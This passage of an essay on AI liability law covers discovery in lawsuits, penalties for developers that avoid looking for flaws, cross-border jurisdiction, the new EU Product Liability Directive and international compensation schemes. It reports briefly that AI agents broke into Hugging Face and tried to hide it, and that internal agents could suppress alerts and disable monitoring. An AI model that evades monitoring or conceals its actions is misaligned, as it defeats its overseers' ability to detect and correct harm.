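OpenAI's conduct after July fits both possibilities. It published a technical report and let two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish their own. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. In October OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both in his complaint, which may lead other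 developers to conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits also force companies to disclose information, because once a case gets past the early motions, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In the 1990s, lawsuits by American states brought out millions of pages from tobacco companies' files. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls, and other studies in which bad publicity from a suit deterred companies more than the damages did.

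Some scholars therefore prefer negligence to strict liability, because a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has to investigate how the company makes decisions. Ramakrishnan doubts that this should decide the matter. He thinks it is unfair to make a family with a good claim spend more to prove it so that the public can learn more. He also expects plaintiffs to investigate anyway, since angry juries award more. The Raine family's allegations about the rushed release support him, although allegations are not yet evidence.

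Discovery of this kind comes late, and a settlement can end it. It also needs a plaintiff, which most near misses lack. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from Bonta's investigation, in which he issued subpoenas before he sued. He complains that OpenAI gave him mostly published material and heavily summarized accounts of selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Either way, an official who could legally demand records learned about incidents that no injured person could have sued over.

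### Penalties for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways in which legislatures could make ignorance more expensive:

- A developer that loses a suit would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the accident. In a milder version, it would pay them only if it had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would pay extra damages if it had not employed competent, independent experts to look for that kind of risk regularly.
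- After a catastrophe, the executives and directors of a developer without such experts would be personally liable for the harm.
- After a catastrophe, a developer would pay extra damages or penalties, and its executives and directors might be personally liable, if it had omitted a safeguard that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

In the example of the $8 million repair, extra damages of $100 million for failing to employ independent experts would double the developer's expected cost of not looking for the flaw, from $5 million to $10 million. It would then be cheaper to look for the flaw and repair it, as long as the experts charged less than $2 million.

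The extra damages work only if the accident becomes known. If victims could trace only one accident in three, staying ignorant would cost the developer about $3.3 million on average, even with the extra $100 million. The extra damages would have to rise to at least $380 million to make looking worthwhile. They are meant to stop developers from hiding accidents, but they deter less when a developer hides its accidents well.

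Personal liability can deter an executive even when the company has little left to lose. But no executive could pay for a catastrophe, and companies often buy insurance to protect their directors, which would weaken the deterrent unless the law forbade such insurance.

The rule about rivals' safeguards could spread good practice quickly, since every developer would have to watch what the others did. It might also discourage a developer from being the first to adopt an expensive safeguard that it expected to drop later. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these penalties can fully offset the temptation not to look, which is one reason he wants independent inspection before harm occurs.

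### Dangers that might give no warning

Small accidents are a good guide to a large one only if both have similar causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The company had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that this was a mistake, because the injury rate was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. Similarly, a developer could reduce harmful chatbot conversations every year without learning whether its agents would attack critical systems.

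Cyberattacks by AI agents now seem likely to give some warning. Agents have already broken into real organizations during tests, and most such break-ins leave traces that a capable victim can find. Smaller frauds and thefts will probably also come before the largest ones. Weil's plan is most likely to work against these dangers, provided that victims can prove who was responsible and think a lawsuit is worthwhile.

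A system that hides its misbehavior is much harder to catch in time. METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents at Hugging Face tried and failed to hide what they had done. The near misses people discover will come disproportionately from systems that hide badly. If later systems hide better, the number of known incidents could fall while the danger grows, and a developer or its insurer might take the lower number as a sign of improved safety.

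An engineered epidemic might also occur without any earlier accident that leads to a lawsuit, so the first plaintiff might be a victim of the epidemic. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon and fails to make one injures nobody and probably keeps the attempt secret. Developers may notice such requests if the model runs on their own computers, but not if the user has downloaded it. An arrest could alert the public, but it would lead to a criminal trial rather than a damages claim.

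If every copy of a model shares a rare fault, the first accident may happen everywhere at once. The CrowdStrike outage showed the general danger of faulty updates, but hospitals could not learn from it about a particular fault in a dosing model. When an electricity network absorbs many small disturbances before it collapses, engineers get useful records of those disturbances, but no one can claim damages for them.

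A gradual loss of human influence would probably give years of public warning, through falling wages or governments that paid less attention to their citizens. Courts could do little with such warnings, because nobody would have an injury to sue over.

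## Can national courts reach a harm that crosses borders?

In the best-known suits over AI, Americans have sued American companies in American courts. But the leading models are used worldwide, so many victims of a widespread failure would live outside the developer's country. Suppose a hospital in Hamburg relies on a dosing model built in California. Because of an error in the model, a patient receives ten times the right dose, which destroys her kidneys. She needs a court that will hear her case, a law that gives her a claim, and a way to collect damages.

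### Which court, and whose law?

A German court would probably hear the case, because German law lets victims sue where the injury happened, even if the company is based abroad. EU law has a similar rule for companies based in another member state. In 1976 the European Court of Justice applied it to a French mine that had dumped salt into the Rhine and damaged a Dutch nursery downstream, and held that the nursery could sue in either France or the Netherlands.

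The court would also apply German law. Under an EU regulation, the law of the victim's own country normally governs a product liability claim if the product was on sale there. A manufacturer can avoid this by showing that it could not reasonably have foreseen its product being sold there, but a developer with customers worldwide would struggle to show that.

American courts are less willing to hear claims against foreign defendants. A British-made metal-cutting machine seriously injured a New Jersey worker's hand, but in *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer in New Jersey, because the company had not directed its business at that state. A Chinese developer that released a model for anyone to download for free could make the same argument.

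The Hamburg patient could instead sue in California, where the developer has its money. But American judges can dismiss a case if they think another country's courts are better placed to hear it. In 1984 a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, at a plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. India's government sued the parent company in New York, but a federal judge sent the case to India in 1986. Three years later Union Carbide settled for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had asked for. An AI case might be harder to dismiss, because the records of how the developer trained and tested its model would be in California, whereas much of the evidence about the Bhopal plant was in India.

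Liability is also harder to establish when an AI product's supply chain crosses borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a January 2026 paper, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. Patients who receive dangerous advice can sue the local company, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer owes them anything.

### Collecting the money

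If the Hamburg patient wins in Germany, she can collect from the developer's assets anywhere in the EU. If those are too small, she has to ask a California court to enforce the judgment. California courts generally enforce foreign money judgments, but the company could object that the German court had no authority over it or that the procedure was unfair.

Such objections can defeat a very large judgment. Courts in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay $9.5 billion for oil pollution in the Amazon. Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador, and in 2014 an American judge barred the plaintiffs from collecting in the United States after finding that their lawyers had won the case through fraud. The plaintiffs also failed to collect in Canada, Brazil and Argentina. Few foreign judgments involve fraud on that scale, but whenever a plaintiff has to collect abroad, the company gets a second chance to defend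 itself.

Restricting a company's access to a market can work better. Taishan, a Chinese company, made wallboard whose fumes corroded the wiring in American homes, and at first it ignored the homeowners' lawsuits. In 2014 a federal judge barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. It returned to court and in 2019 agreed to pay $248 million. The same threat would work on a developer that sells subscriptions in the victim's country, but not on one that gives its model away and earns nothing there.

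Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments. A general treaty of this kind, the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, is already in force in the EU and Britain. The United States signed it in 2022 but had not ratified it by 2025. Even if it did, the convention would do little to help the Hamburg patient. It covers a judgment for injury only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country where the court sits, and the developer would argue that its act was training the model in California.

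The convention also lets a country refuse to enforce damages that go beyond the plaintiff's actual loss, as German courts already do. In 1992 Germany's highest civil court enforced the compensatory part of a Californian judgment but not the $400,000 in punitive damages. Under such a rule, the patients in Weil's clinical-trial example could collect only $10 million of their $2.01 billion abroad. A treaty that supported his plan would have to explicitly cover punitive damages, which many countries regard as a form of criminal punishment.

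### Would developers move?

Weil worries that strict liability in one country would drive AI development to more lenient ones. A developer would not benefit from moving its laboratory alone, because it would still be liable for harm to people in the country it left. It would also have to move its assets and usually give up its customers in that country.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in profit from American customers and expects strict liability to cost it $2 billion a year. It will stay in the market and pay. If it earned only $1 billion there, it would do better to leave. Americans would then lose the product but still face the danger, since criminals could use the model against them from abroad, and an epidemic or a computer worm would not stop at the border. Lenient countries therefore most attract developers with few customers and little property in the strict country,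 and those developers are also the hardest to make pay.

### What the new European directive changes

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, would strengthen the Hamburg patient's claim. It covers products first placed on the EU market after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 rules it replaces will continue to apply to earlier products. A May 2026 correction changed the date from December 9 to December 8.

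The directive makes software a product, a question that American courts have left open. According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, this includes software reached over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The patient has to prove that the model was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so she does not have to describe a better design, which many American courts would require her to do.

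If the claimant's case is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, and it presumes causation if the harm is typical of the defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

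The presumptions help most when something has plainly gone wrong in an individual case, such as a tenfold overdose. They help less with a fault that raises a death rate from 2% to 2.5%. A court might presume that the fault caused a particular death, but the developer could answer with statistics showing that four out of five of the patients who died would have died anyway.

Several other provisions matter for large accidents. A developer cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, as CrowdStrike did with Delta, and it owes no less if a criminal also contributed to the harm. Countries can no longer cap total liability, as Germany's old law did at €85 million per manufacturer for all deaths and injuries from the same defect. Under that cap, 5,000 patients seriously injured by a dosing fault would have received at most €17,000 each on average.

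The directive also gives Europeans someone in the EU to sue when a manufacturer is based elsewhere, because the manufacturer's importer or authorized representative in the EU is liable too. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models must have such a representative under the AI Act. But a representative may be a small firm that could never pay for a serious accident. In response to this problem, the German parliament made a nonbinding request that the government consider compulsory insurance for representatives and a privately funded compensation scheme, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

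A developer's best defense is likely to be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This matters greatly for failures that take everyone by surprise. But under the recitals, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior, and courts will have to decide how that fits with the defense. Countries may also drop the defense. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine that are keeping it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

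### Which systemic harms it leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for compensation by themselves.

If an AI fault stopped card payments for a week, shops would have no claim under the directive for their lost sales. The directive also would not cover a distorted election or a gradual loss of human influence. It would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face either, because the victim was a company and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service.

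False statements by chatbots are a harder case because, under the recitals, information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper once mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the old rules. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would argue that the words were information, while the victim would argue that the software had malfunctioned.

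Free and open-source software is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. The exemption clearly covers a volunteer, but it is less clear whether it covers a large company that publishes a model for free and makes its money elsewhere.

### How many countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, while twelve others had drafts. Germany published its law on October 27, bringing the total to at least four. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia in early November, but Reed Smith is probably right about Lithuania because it gives the act's date and number.

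Other countries were going to be late. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill on November 19 that would take effect on January 1, 2027. Ireland had published no draft by December 4, although its government said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In August, Reed Smith found no public progress in Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg or Malta.

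The delay matters to victims because they cannot use a directive directly against a private company. A patient in Lisbon would have to rely on Portugal's older law, though she might be able to sue Portugal for losses caused by the delay. EU directives no longer bind Britain, but its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products there too. The commission's final report is due in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

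### The directive that Europe abandoned

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue over carelessness rather than a defective product. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a company that refused had broken its duty of care. Courts would also have presumed a causal link between a company's carelessness and an AI system's output if the plaintiff showed that the company was careless, that this probably influenced the output, and that the output harmed her. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

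Businesses and victims of discrimination could also have used these rules. But each country would still have decided which losses to compensate. French law can compensate purely financial losses and German law generally does not, so after a payments failure the directive might have helped a shop in France but not one in Germany.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The decision was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the testing and development of AI, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Arba Kokalari,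 a Swedish conservative, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But victims cannot claim damages under the AI Act.

Italy has acted alone. Since September 30, 2026, people harmed by an AI system there can obtain evidence, rely on a presumption of causation and claim directly from the company's insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

### What international schemes have paid

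Governments have sometimes agreed in advance how to compensate people for harm that crosses borders. The simplest arrangement, a 1972 convention on objects that fall from space, makes the launching country liable for damage on the ground even if no one was careless. The injured country claims directly from the launching country's government.

In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and cleanup and claimed C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about a fifth of the cost, without admitting liability. The 1972 Space Liability Convention provides for a commission to hear disputes, but the commission's decisions bind the two countries only if both agree beforehand.

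An international scheme regularly compensates victims of oil spills. Shipowners are strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance, and companies that import oil by sea contribute to an international fund for losses above that limit. When the tanker *Erika* broke apart off Brittany in 1999, victims received about €130 million from the ship's insurer and the fund. French courts later also ordered the oil company Total and others to pay about €200 million in damages. Over more than four decades, such funds have paid roughly £750 million for about 150 spills, perhaps a fifth of what Parametrix estimated the CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies. The United States never joined the current scheme and relies on its own law.

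The treaties on nuclear accidents are the most elaborate, but they have been used the least. They make the plant's operator bear all the liability, as the American Price-Anderson Act does. Under the Paris Convention and a supplement to it, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member countries jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. The courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims, and the other members have to enforce their judgments. Weil's treaty would need the same arrangement.

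These layers have never been used after a major accident. The Soviet Union belonged to none of the nuclear liability treaties when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the countries downwind. Britain, for example, compensated its own sheep farmers. Japan had not joined any of them either when the Fukushima disaster happened.

### Could AI have a similar scheme?

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* draws on these nuclear treaties and on the no-fault scheme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines supplied through the Covax program. That scheme could pay people in war zones and in countries whose courts barely worked, without requiring them to sue a foreign manufacturer. The paper does not propose a particular institution for AI, but it concludes that a workable system would probably combine strict liability, compensation funds, a rule about which company pays, and risk-sharing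 between countries.

Each of these is harder to arrange for AI. A reactor operator is a large company on a known site, while the company that runs an AI system may be a startup in a poor country that could not pay for a serious accident. Making the model's developer pay instead would solve that problem, but developers would object that they cannot control what others build. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident, which is much harder to define than an oil spill. If the treaty required as much insurance as the Paris Convention does, poorer countries might be unable to join.

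According to the paper, rivalry between the United States and China is a further obstacle, since each has a reason to let other countries bear some of the risk. Chernobyl supports this concern. A compensation treaty does little for victims if the country where the accident happens has not joined it, as the Soviet Union had not, and almost all frontier developers are in the United States or China.

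### When a government is responsible

Liability is weaker still if the dangerous system belongs to a government. Americans can sue their federal government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but the act rules out punitive damages and claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military plane's sonic boom, the Supreme Court decided that the act does not allow strict liability either. If the government took over a frontier developer, punitive damages and strict liability, the two main parts of Weil's plan, would no longer apply to it, and a victim in Hamburg could not use the act at all.

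Private companies that work for the military have some protection too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. A developer could try the same defense for a model built to military requirements, although it would be hard to write precise specifications for how a model behaves.

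Suing a foreign government is usually harder. An American living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia's government had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his family's calls. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed his case because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. American law lifts a foreign state's immunity for this kind of claim only if the whole wrong happened in the United States. A lawsuit over an AI attack that a foreign government launched from abroad would usually fail for the same reason.

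Governments can agree to give up their immunity, as they did for satellites. But because officials respond more to politics than to costs, Weil thinks government use of AI will need other safeguards, such as systems designed to follow the law.
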